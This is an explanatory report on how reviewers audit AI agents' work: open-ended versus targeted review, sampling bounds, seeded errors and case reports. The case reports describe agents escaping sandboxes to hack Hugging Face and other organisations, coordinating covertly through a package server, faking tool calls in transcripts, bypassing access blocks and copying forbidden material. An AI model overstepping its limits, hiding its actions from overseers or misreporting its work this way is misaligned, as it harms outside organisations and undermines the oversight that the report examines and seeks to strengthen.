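# How reviewers audit the work of AI agents when they do not know what to look for

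## What agents hand over and how it is reviewed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses the next action, repeating this loop until it stops. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, distinguish agents, which determine on their own how to get a task done, from chatbots, which mainly answer their users turn by turn. The person who set the task often sees only the request and the outcome.

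Much of this work is software, and it usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into a shared codebase. The payments company Stripe reports in *Minions*, an account of its own coding agents, that each week it merges more than 1,300 pull requests containing no human-written code. A run there typically starts with a chat message and ends with a pull request, with no person involved in between, but people still review the result.

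Elsewhere, human review is becoming less common. Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company until April 2026. As pull requests per developer doubled there, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

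A hypothetical company's agents make 1,200 changes to its billing system in one week. In one of these changes, an agent makes invoicing faster, as an engineer asked. It also replaces the company's rounding function with the one from the programming language's standard library, which nobody asked for and the agent does not mention. The old function rounded half a cent up, while the new one rounds it to the nearest even cent, as many standard libraries do, so a charge of $10.125 becomes $10.12 instead of $10.13. The change affects only about half of the charges that land exactly on half a cent.

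### What an agent leaves behind

An agent's work product is everything it hands over or leaves behind, and the rounding change shows up differently in each part.

Anyone can try the finished billing system, but that only shows how it handles the invoices somebody thinks to run, and an ordinary invoice comes out the same under both rules. It also reveals little about how the agent built the system. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives a similar reason for looking beyond pass rates: two agents that complete the same share of tasks can differ in how often they misreport their progress or take disruptive actions. An analysis or a written report is even harder to try out. A growth figure of 4.2% looks the same whichever data went into it, so a reviewer who wants to check it needs its provenance, the recorded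 link from a result back to the code, data and steps that produced it.

The diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. For code, it is the most exact record of what changed. The rounding change appears in it as one line removed and one added, among several hundred. But a reviewer cannot tell from those two lines that the finance department relies on the old rule, or which other parts of the system call the function. The diff also cannot contain a change that the agent should have made but didn't. Financial auditors face the same limit. Under *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, the regulator of American company auditors, an auditor cannot find omitted purchases by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from a source that includes them, such as later payments.

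Agents submit each diff with their own description of the change, which is quick to read and usually about right. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are consistently close in meaning to their diffs, and Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, counted only 406 clear mismatches among 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. They used a crude score based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the change touches the kinds of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. On a hand-labelled set, the score missed nearly half of the real mismatches.

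Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 descriptions that matched their diffs only partly or badly. The most common defect, at 45.4%, was a change that the agent claimed but the diff did not contain. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes. Reviewers can catch a false claim by checking the diff for the claimed change, but when a description leaves a change out, they don't know what to look for. The rounding change is an omission, and one unmentioned line in an otherwise accurate description would hardly change any similarity score.

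Agents also write tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. The value of a passing test as evidence depends on whether it would fail if the code were wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents written specifications of 165 applications, asking for a complete set of tests for each, and running those tests on copies of the applications with one planted fault per copy. The tests from the best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults and those from GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, although more than 90% of both agents' tests correctly passed on the version without a planted fault. In one example, a command had to accept several file paths and the faulty copy ignored the second, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test missed the fault because it checked only one path.

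In that experiment the agents worked from the specification alone. An agent that tests its own code can build the same misunderstanding into both. *TDD-Agent* (2026) studies an agent that revises code and tests together. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's own tests, which the researchers had held back. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features in successive stages, compares agents' own test results with the results of hidden tests. When an agent's last test of its own work had passed, the code went on to pass 52.9% of the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own result was a very weak predictor. When agents stopped with a test still failing, they blamed an unrelated or older problem in 321 of 367 cases. They had first run the test on the starting code, to see whether it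 already failed there, in only 23 of those 321 cases.

In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark of coding agents, the agents tested what a function should do but rarely tested what should stay unchanged. An agent making the rounding change has no reason to write a test with a charge of $10.125 if it does not treat rounding as part of its task.

The transcript is the step-by-step record of the run: the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. A reviewer could use it to find when the agent swapped the function, and perhaps why. Dubois and colleagues note that the logs may also cover file operations and network requests. But transcripts can be hard to review because of their length. A single exercise at the AI Security Institute produced 6,390 task attempts, many with transcripts as long as a novel. A transcript can also be incomplete in a way that is easy to overlook.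 When an agent runs a script, the transcript shows the command and the script's printed output, which may leave out much of what the script did.

Some of an agent's actions don't change the repository, which holds the code and its history, so no diff will show them. With the right permissions, an agent can alter a database or change a server setting. Suppose the billing agent had tested its faster code by regenerating last month's invoices in the live database. Undoing the pull request would restore the old function but leave the wrong invoices in the database. To find such effects, a reviewer has to check the affected systems or their logs. Stripe limits the problem by running its agents on isolated machines, without access to real user data, production services or unrestricted internet connections.

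### What the reviewer knows beforehand

How hard the rounding change is to find depends a great deal on what the reviewer knows before she opens anything.

Suppose a reviewer knows what kind of fault to look for and where. Someone in finance has noticed that cents have been missing since Tuesday, and only one change that day touched invoices. The reviewer opens its diff, finds the rounding function, runs it on $10.125 and has her answer within minutes.

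Suppose instead that the reviewer doesn't know where to look. Another team has just had trouble with rounding, and she wants to know whether any of the week's 1,200 changes caused the same problem. She can search all the diffs for the names of rounding functions. She can also produce a month of old invoices with both last week's code and this week's, and compare the totals. The text search may miss the problem because an agent can alter rounding without touching any line that mentions it, for instance by storing amounts in a different number format. The comparison may also miss it if no charge that month fell on half a cent. Still, a computer can do most of the searching, and she knows what she is looking for.

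If the reviewer knows neither what kind of fault to look for nor where it is, she has only a pull request called "Speed up invoice generation", several hundred changed lines, passing tests, and a summary that describes the speed-up correctly. She can see that a standard function has replaced a home-made one, but this looks like tidying, which many reviewers would welcome. To catch the fault, she has to think of checking whether the two functions round half a cent the same way. She could just as reasonably check tax, time zones, access rights or duplicate charges, and nothing in the pull request indicates which to choose.

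Open-ended review is inspection with no stated fault in mind. Targeted review is inspection for a named kind of fault, or of items picked out by a risk signal, such as changes to code that handles money. A risk signal narrows down where to look but not what to look for, so a reviewer may choose an item for its risk and then read it with no particular fault in mind. The PCAOB makes a related distinction for auditors, who often know that certain accounts are more likely to contain misstatements and plan their work accordingly. It says sampling is especially useful for the other accounts, about which auditors have "no special knowledge".

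### Two ways to miss a fault

The reviewers at the invented company have 40 hours for the week's work. Each change is one item, a unit that a reviewer can choose to inspect. An item takes 15 minutes, so the reviewers can read 160 of the 1,200 changes. Reading all of them would take 300 hours, and spreading the 40 hours evenly would leave two minutes for each. Even if the reviewers could understand every change, they would not have time to read them all properly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this argument about AI research in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They expect the volume of agents' output to threaten human oversight long before the output passes expert understanding.

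The rounding change can now go undetected because nobody opens it, which has a probability of about 87% if the reviewers draw their 160 items at random. It can also go undetected because somebody opens it and does not notice the fault. The recognition rate is the chance that a reviewer who inspects a faulty item notices the fault. Auditors call the first danger sampling risk and the second nonsampling risk. A bigger sample cannot remove the second, as the PCAOB standard explains, because an auditor who fails to recognise errors in the documents he examines would miss them even if he examined every document.

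*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) explains why a competent reviewer might miss a fault. A programmer who works on unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first or will probably get nowhere. But someone reviewing an agent's change that already passes its tests can approve it in the mistaken belief that he understands it. Language models also generate probable text, so even their faulty code tends to look right, and people are prone to automation bias, the habit of checking less when a machine has made the suggestion. Spinellis bases his argument on general psychology and on studies of automation in other fields. It makes a low recognition rate plausible but doesn't provide an estimate of that rate.

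The probability that the week's review finds the rounding change is the chance that a reviewer opens it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then recognizes the fault. With a recognition rate of one half, a figure chosen only for illustration, this is 160/1,200 × 1/2, a little under 7%. Adding reviewers raises the first chance but not the second. Warning them about rounding raises the second, but doesn't help if the change is among the 1,040 that nobody opens. Reading faster raises the first and lowers the second. At seven and a half minutes per change, the reviewers would get through 320 changes, but they would be more likely to find the fault only if their recognition rate fell by less than half.

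## Case reports: how faults in agents' work came to light

The 7% chance of finding the rounding change covers only the week's review. A customer could still complain about an invoice months later, or another team could notice the same mistake in its own work and search the old changes for more. Several incidents made public in 2026 were discovered in roughly these ways, and others through automatic alarms. Most of them happened while AI companies were testing their agents' hacking skills, and a break-in is easier to notice than a half-cent rounding error. But the companies recorded what the agents did and published dates, so we can compare when a fault happened with when somebody found it.

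### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a program through a particular security hole, and some of its tasks are probably impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. They used it to leave each other messages and then found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

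Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in was flagged by a system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in the company's security data. By then the agents had been inside the network for three days, MyJoyOnline reports. Once the company knew of the break-in, it used AI agents to help work through more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traces the campaign back to 9 July. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model the attacker had used.

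OpenAI took longer to find out that the agents were its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of its security tools flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, which supported the connection to OpenAI.

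By then, 12 days had passed since the agents got onto the internet. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a similar account, quoting people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

Both companies made their discoveries through routine monitoring, but OpenAI was also lucky. The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to follow up. Hugging Face might still have traced the server's name, and OpenAI would then have learned about its agents' attack from Hugging Face.

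### Warnings that staff had already seen

OpenAI's staff had seen the same behaviour several times before the break-in. The agents began leaving each other notes on Artifactory on 12 May, when one asked for a file missing from its task. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access.

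On 27 June a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network for open connections. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way further into the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and late on 4 July the server went down. People trying to restore it found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had taken control of the server as an administrator. This was the nearest thing to an accidental find in the whole sequence. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had identified and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within a day or so. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message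 board or understand why the communication between agents mattered.

The staff who dealt with the alert of 27 June described the evidence correctly. They erred afterwards, in judging how serious it was and deciding whom to tell, so a higher recognition rate would not have helped.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is partly fair. OpenAI lists the alerts that turned out to matter, but doesn't say how many similar ones its staff had rightly dismissed. Without that number, it's hard to judge how unreasonable the decision of 27 June was.

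Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards. OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and it says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made this claim after studying the attack closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a kind of fault that nobody has seen yet.

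### Searching old records for a newly found fault

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in. Two days later Anthropic began a look-back search, a search of past records for a newly discovered kind of fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search in enough detail to follow it step by step.

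Anthropic started from the known case, in which models had escaped from a sealed test, and asked whether the model in any of its own tests had reached the internet when it should have had no access. It then looked for evidence of internet access in the records of 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have gone online. On the first day it found transcripts suspicious enough that it stopped all its hacking tests, and by the next day, 24 July, it had identified three real incidents involving six runs.

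In each incident, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and had to find a hidden piece of information. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped with the tests. While searching for the information, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The earliest incident dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in the transcripts for months. The evidence was also clear. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that it had reached a real system, but carried on. Nobody outside Anthropic had reported the incidents, and the two organisations it had reached by the time it published had noticed nothing. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security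 systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until it searched its own transcripts.

Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But reading a modest sample would probably not have been enough. The six runs were among 141,006, so someone who picked 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of them. A look-back search can cover all the runs because it checks each one for the same narrow thing, and a computer can do most of the checking.

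A look-back search can miss cases of the fault it is meant to find, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many it may have missed. One way to check is to start from a different set of records. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did this during a six-day investigation at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. It later searched for the address of the message board together with the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This second search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

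To check whether their transcripts were missing much of the board's activity, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. Financial auditors look for unrecorded purchases in the same way. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check covers only what agents did on this board, and the investigators found that some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

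The records may also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. A search for a particular command would miss it if an agent had disguised it this way.

A look-back search is practical because its question is narrow, but that also limits what it can find. Anthropic looked specifically for internet access, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also notes. If Claude had stayed offline in one of the 141,006 runs but misreported its results, the search would have missed that run. At the billing company, a search for altered rounding would likewise miss a wrong tax rate. Someone reading the search results may notice another fault, but only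 in the items the search returned.

Reviewers can widen the search by adding more questions. OpenAI searched millions of past runs for cheating, attempts to probe the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents. In one training run, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI learned about this form of cheating while investigating the Hugging Face attack. Cheating, probing and unauthorised messages had all played a part in that attack, so even this wider search covered only kinds of behaviour already seen there.

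The outside investigation was narrower. OpenAI set the period it covered, and the seven questions that the investigators agreed with the company did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents. Anthropic says it will expand its continuous monitoring of transcripts for unexpected behaviour. This is an attempt to find faults that nobody has described yet, which is much harder than a look-back search.

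### Faults in a report and on a government website

Outsiders found a different kind of fault in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had prepared for an Australian government department. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, academics noticed in August 2025 that the $439,000 report cited works that did not exist and misattributed a legal quotation. Deloitte acknowledged making limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee. Any checks the firm made before delivering the report had missed the invented references. Academics who know a field are well placed to spot such references because they notice unfamiliar titles by familiar authors, which other readers would have no reason to question.

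In another entry in the same database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine on 18 June 2026 reportedly got round repeated access blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. The blocks should have made the run stand out from ordinary research tasks, but OpenAI had not noticed it through routine review.

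### How people discover fraud

Fraud investigators have tracked how cases come to light for much longer than AI companies have. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners publishes a *Report to the Nations* every two years about fraud that people commit against their own employers. In the 2024 edition, 43% of the frauds first came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit uncovered 14%, management review 13% and external audit 3%, while 5% came to light by accident.

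The association gathered these 1,921 cases through a survey that asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest fraud they had recently investigated. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The percentages therefore describe large, solved cases. Each case counts once, under the method that first uncovered it.

There are too few agent incidents to calculate percentages, but most fit similar categories. The discoveries that followed the Artifactory outage were accidental. The academics who wrote about Deloitte's references acted much like tipsters. Hugging Face and OpenAI relied on automated monitoring. Anthropic's search was closest to an internal audit, although a fault at another company prompted it.

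Tips may be harder to come by when agents do the work. A tip requires somebody who sees the wrongdoing and objects to it, and an agent often works alone. No colleague was there when the billing agent replaced the rounding function. Agents that work together may not object either. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents joined even though they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task.

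### What the cases leave out

The fraud cases and the agent incidents share a selection bias because both include only faults that somebody found. The agent incidents also overrepresent faults that affect outsiders or set off alarms. For example, Hugging Face was running its own monitoring system and had good reason to investigate, while a customer whose invoice is one cent too low has little reason to check it or complain.

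Incident reports are also biased in the other direction. They include many of the failures of routine review and few of its successes, because when a reviewer catches a fault before a change goes live, the developer normally corrects it and nobody writes a report.

Some faults that companies know about also stay out of public view. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. Google also confirmed an incident after a press report, in September 2026, though it had happened during a test in May. The date of such a confirmation shows when the public found out, but the company may have known much earlier.

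Even a complete list of known faults would not show how well each method of finding them works, unless we also knew how much work people had reviewed and how many faults it contained. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is unusual in giving the amount of work searched, but it applies to only one kind of fault. Suppose the billing company knows of ten faults, nine from customer complaints and one from review. Its list would look the same whether there were ten faults in total, of which complaints uncovered 90%, or 1,000, of which complaints uncovered less than 1%.

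## Sampling theory: what reading part of the work can establish

By reading a random sample of the week's changes, reviewers can estimate an upper limit on how many faults there are beyond the ten on the billing company's list, which they can't do from the list alone. Because chance alone decides which changes they read, they can calculate how likely they were to miss every faulty one.

### What a clean sample rules out

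Suppose the reviewers read n random changes and find nothing wrong. Call the share of faulty changes p. Each change they draw is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the fault rate, the less likely this becomes. The probability is exactly 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If reviewers read n randomly chosen changes and none is faulty, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, they would have drawn at least one faulty change more than 95% of the time. For samples of more than about 30, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

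*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small trials of new treatments. In its example, up to 31% of patients who take a certain cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients take the drug together with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the protective treatment is below 31%. But they can't conclude that the treatment is harmless, a mistake Carter and Woolson warn against in small trials.

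The 95% means that reviewers who use this method will set the bound too low at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this week's fault rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how common faults were likely to be before anyone looked.

For a sample of 160, 0.05^(1/160) is 0.9815, so the bound is 1.85%, or 22 of the 1,200 changes. This is slightly too high because the formula assumes an unlimited number of changes, and the reviewers have already cleared 160 of the 1,200. An exact calculation gives 20. If the batch contained 20 faulty changes, a random sample of 160 would miss all of them 5.6% of the time. With 21, this falls below 5%, to 4.8%. So even if the reviewers find nothing wrong, there could be 20 faulty changes among the 1,040 they did not read.

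Auditors use samples similarly. In one PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a company breaking one of its own procedures in up to 5% of cases. If the auditor checks 60 cases and finds no breaches, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. The formula gives a similar result, with a bound of 4.9% for 60 clean items. If the auditor finds two or more breaches, the risk may be too high.

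### How many changes to read

The reviewers can also choose a fault rate and work out how many changes they need to read to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a fault rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, so reviewers need 299 changes. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure for checking how often a detector of AI-written text raises a false alarm.

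At 15 minutes each, 299 changes take about 75 hours to read, nearly twice the reviewers' weekly budget. An exact calculation for a batch of 1,200 with 12 faulty changes lowers the number to 264, which takes 66 hours. But if only one change is faulty, the reviewers have to read 1,140 changes, or 95% of the batch, for a 95% chance of opening it. If they read the 160 they have time for, the chance is 13%.

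The size of a batch matters much less once the batch is large. A sample of 299 is as good for a million changes as for 50,000. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish version of an international standard, lists the number of items in a large population as having a negligible effect on sample size.

Random sampling is therefore good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose using it for a common problem, with audits that test whether developers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. If a quarter of the pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The same arithmetic appears in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which describes a way to audit AI research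 agents by running them repeatedly. An event with a 1% chance of happening in each run has only a 62% chance of appearing at least once in 96 runs.

These figures assume that the n items are independent draws. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers on code with planted faults and found no errors among 178 claims by one version of the system. By the rule of three, the error rate would be below 1.7%. Kwon gives a more cautious 2.1% but declines to treat it as a bound. The 178 claims came from eight cases, each run three times, so they weren't independent. If all the claims in a case were right or wrong together, the sample would amount to eight observations, and the upper bound would be 31%.

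Billing reviewers who draw individual changes from the full list avoid this problem, even if the agents repeat the same mistake in similar changes. They would run into it if they drew eight tasks, read all the changes in each, and counted every change as a separate draw. Their conclusion covers only the batch they drew from, because next week's changes may come from different prompts or a newer model.

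Reviewers should settle the sample size before they start. If they instead fix each fault they find and restart the count until they have read 160 changes in a row without a fault, the run proves very little, because given enough changes they will eventually get one at almost any fault rate.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that separate 95% bounds for different kinds of fault do not give a joint 95% guarantee. If ten reviewers each check a different kind of fault on their own random sample, the chance that at least one of their bounds is wrong can be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds, each reviewer can allow only a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the clean sample needed to bound the fault rate at 1% from 299 to 528. Reviewers can avoid this problem by checking a single sample for all ten kinds of fault.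 If they find none, one 95% bound covers all ten.

### Random and haphazard selection

Reviewers often pick items without a system, trying to take a bit of everything. Auditors call this haphazard selection. IAASA tells auditors who use it to avoid conscious bias, such as skipping hard-to-find documents or the first entry on each page. The PCAOB names both haphazard and random-based selection as ways to get a representative sample of transactions.

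But IAASA also rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling, in which the auditor calculates the risk of having drawn a misleading sample. The clean-sample bound requires statistical sampling. The calculation needs each item's chance of selection, which is unknown when a person picks items by feel. An auditor can still combine a haphazard sample with other evidence and reach a judgement, but can't attach a confidence level to that judgement.

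Suppose half of the week's changes are long, and the reviewers, who are short of time, choose 128 short changes and 32 long ones without noticing that they favor short ones. A long change then has a 5.3% chance of selection instead of 13.3%. The rounding change is several hundred lines long, so they would be less likely to select it. Reviewers can deliberately read some kinds of change more often than others and still get a valid estimate, provided they know each change's chance of selection and correct for it.

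Taking every eighth change from a random starting point usually works as well as a random draw. It fails if the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval, for instance if the agents submit changes in cycles of eight and always put the changes to invoices third. Reading everything from Monday morning is worse, because changes made at about the same time tend to resemble each other. IAASA therefore advises auditors that they can rarely draw valid conclusions about a whole population from one block of it.

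A random number generator takes care of all this at almost no cost, since the company already has a numbered list of its changes.

### When the reader overlooks faults

In practice, a clean sample is one in which the reviewers noticed no faulty changes, rather than one that contains none, as assumed so far. If they notice a share r of the faults they read, they report a fault in a randomly chosen change with probability p × r. A sample with no reported faults therefore limits p × r, and dividing that limit by r gives the limit on p.

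If a reviewer notices 30% of the faulty changes they read, each faulty change has a 4% chance of being caught, which is its 13.3% chance of being in the sample multiplied by 30%. The 30% is illustrative, though experiments on human reviewers have measured real rates. The chance that the reviewer misses all D faulty changes is about 0.96^D, which stays above 5% until D passes 73. With perfect recognition, the chance is about 0.867^D, which stays above 5% only until D passes 20. At the 30% rate, a week with no reported faults is therefore compatible with up to about 73 faulty changes, and the chance of catching the single rounding change is 4% instead of 13%.

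The table gives the number of randomly chosen changes that reviewers need to read from a large batch to have a 95% chance of reporting at least one fault.

| Share of changes that are faulty | If reviewers notice every fault | If they notice 30% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 |

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when a trial reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

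If the recognition rate is zero, no sample is large enough to reveal the error. A reviewer who doesn't know that the two rounding functions treat half a cent differently will approve the rounding change every time she reads it. She would find nothing wrong whether the batch contained one such change or 500, so she can't estimate from her result how many there are. Random selection makes the changes she reads typical of the batch, but it doesn't help her recognize the error.

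An average recognition rate can conceal such a blind spot. Reviewers might notice 60% of the faults in access rights and none of those in rounding. If the two kinds were equally common, the average rate would be 30%, and the limit of 73 would hold. But in a week when all the faults were in rounding, there could be any number of them and reviewers would notice none.

The PCAOB believes auditors can reduce this kind of risk to a negligible level through good planning and supervision. That may be reasonable for an audit, because IAASA requires auditors to clearly understand what counts as an error before they start. In open-ended review, reviewers have no such definition.

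### A clean audit of AutoAnalysis

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a set of AI agents that search for experiments on people working with AI, read them and combine their results. By 26 October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. To check the extracted data, the researchers built an audit agent on a model from a different company. It compared the data with the original papers field by field for a random sample of 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

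With n = 30, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, so the audit is compatible with errors in about 40 of the 420 papers.

The paper is the right unit to count because the audit agent drew papers, not individual results. Thirty papers contain about 140 results on average, and counting 140 clean results separately would give a bound of 2.1%. But if an agent misreads a paper's main table, it may get every result from that paper wrong, as with the claims in Kwon's eight cases.

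Even the 9.5% limit holds only if the sample was random and the audit agent noticed every error. Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure how often it noticed errors. If it noticed the errors in only half of the faulty papers, the limit would be 19%. They acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, and that agreement between the agents does not establish accuracy. They also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

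The audit agent also checked an earlier stage, in which another agent had read the full papers and decided which to include. The two agreed on 25 of 30 decisions (83%), and in the other five the audit agent could not get the full text. Under IAASA's standard for financial auditors, an item counts as an error if the auditor can carry out neither the check nor a suitable alternative. By that rule, all five would count as errors.

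### Planting known faults

Vaccaro and colleagues could have estimated their audit agent's recognition rate by changing some of the extracted numbers before the audit and counting how many of the changes it detected. Faults planted this way are called seeded errors.

At the billing company, a colleague plants 20 faults in the 160 changes that the reviewers are about to read. The reviewers find six of them, a recognition rate of 30%. They also find three real faults. If they notice real faults as often as planted ones, those three are 30% of the real faults in the sample, so there were about ten and the reviewers missed seven. At the same rate, the week's 1,200 changes would contain about 75 real faults.

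The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Six finds out of 20 are compatible with a recognition rate between about 12% and 54%, which would put the number of real faults in the sample between about six and 25. Kwon also mixed in 12 fabricated claims to test the procedure that judged whether reviewers' claims were true. The procedure rejected all 12, but Kwon reports only that the rejection rate is at least 75%, because the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in 12.

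Planted faults may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a language model reviewed medical manuscripts with 27 planted faults and found 11. It found five of the six misnamed reporting guidelines but only one of the nine breaches of style conventions. If such a reviewer also found three real faults, the estimated total of real faults would be about four using its detection rate for misnamed guidelines, but 27 using its rate for style breaches. The estimate depends heavily on which faults are planted, and people can't deliberately plant kinds of faults they haven't thought of.

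A vague comment can leave it unclear whether a reviewer has found a planted fault. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges decided whether reviewers had found the planted faults. The researchers also gave the judges descriptions of six sham defects per document to see how often they would wrongly credit a reviewer with finding one. Correcting the results for these mistakes assumes that the judges err equally often on the problems that reviewers find for themselves. Testing this assumption would require independent human labels.

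### Comparing two reviewers

A team can also estimate the number of missed faults without planting any, by having two people review the same changes separately. Suppose Ana finds ten faults and Ben finds eight, and four of these are the same. Ana found half of Ben's faults. If she found half of all the faults, her ten are half of the total, so there are 20. Together they found 14 different faults, which leaves six that both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations, by catching and marking some animals and then counting how many of the next catch have marks.

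This assumes that the faults Ben found are no easier for Ana to notice than the others. Usually they are easier. Suppose there are 40 faults, ten easy and 30 hard. Ana notices 70% of the easy ones, Ben notices 50%, and each notices 10% of the hard ones. On average, Ana will find ten faults and Ben eight, with about four in common. Their estimate is again 20, half the true number.

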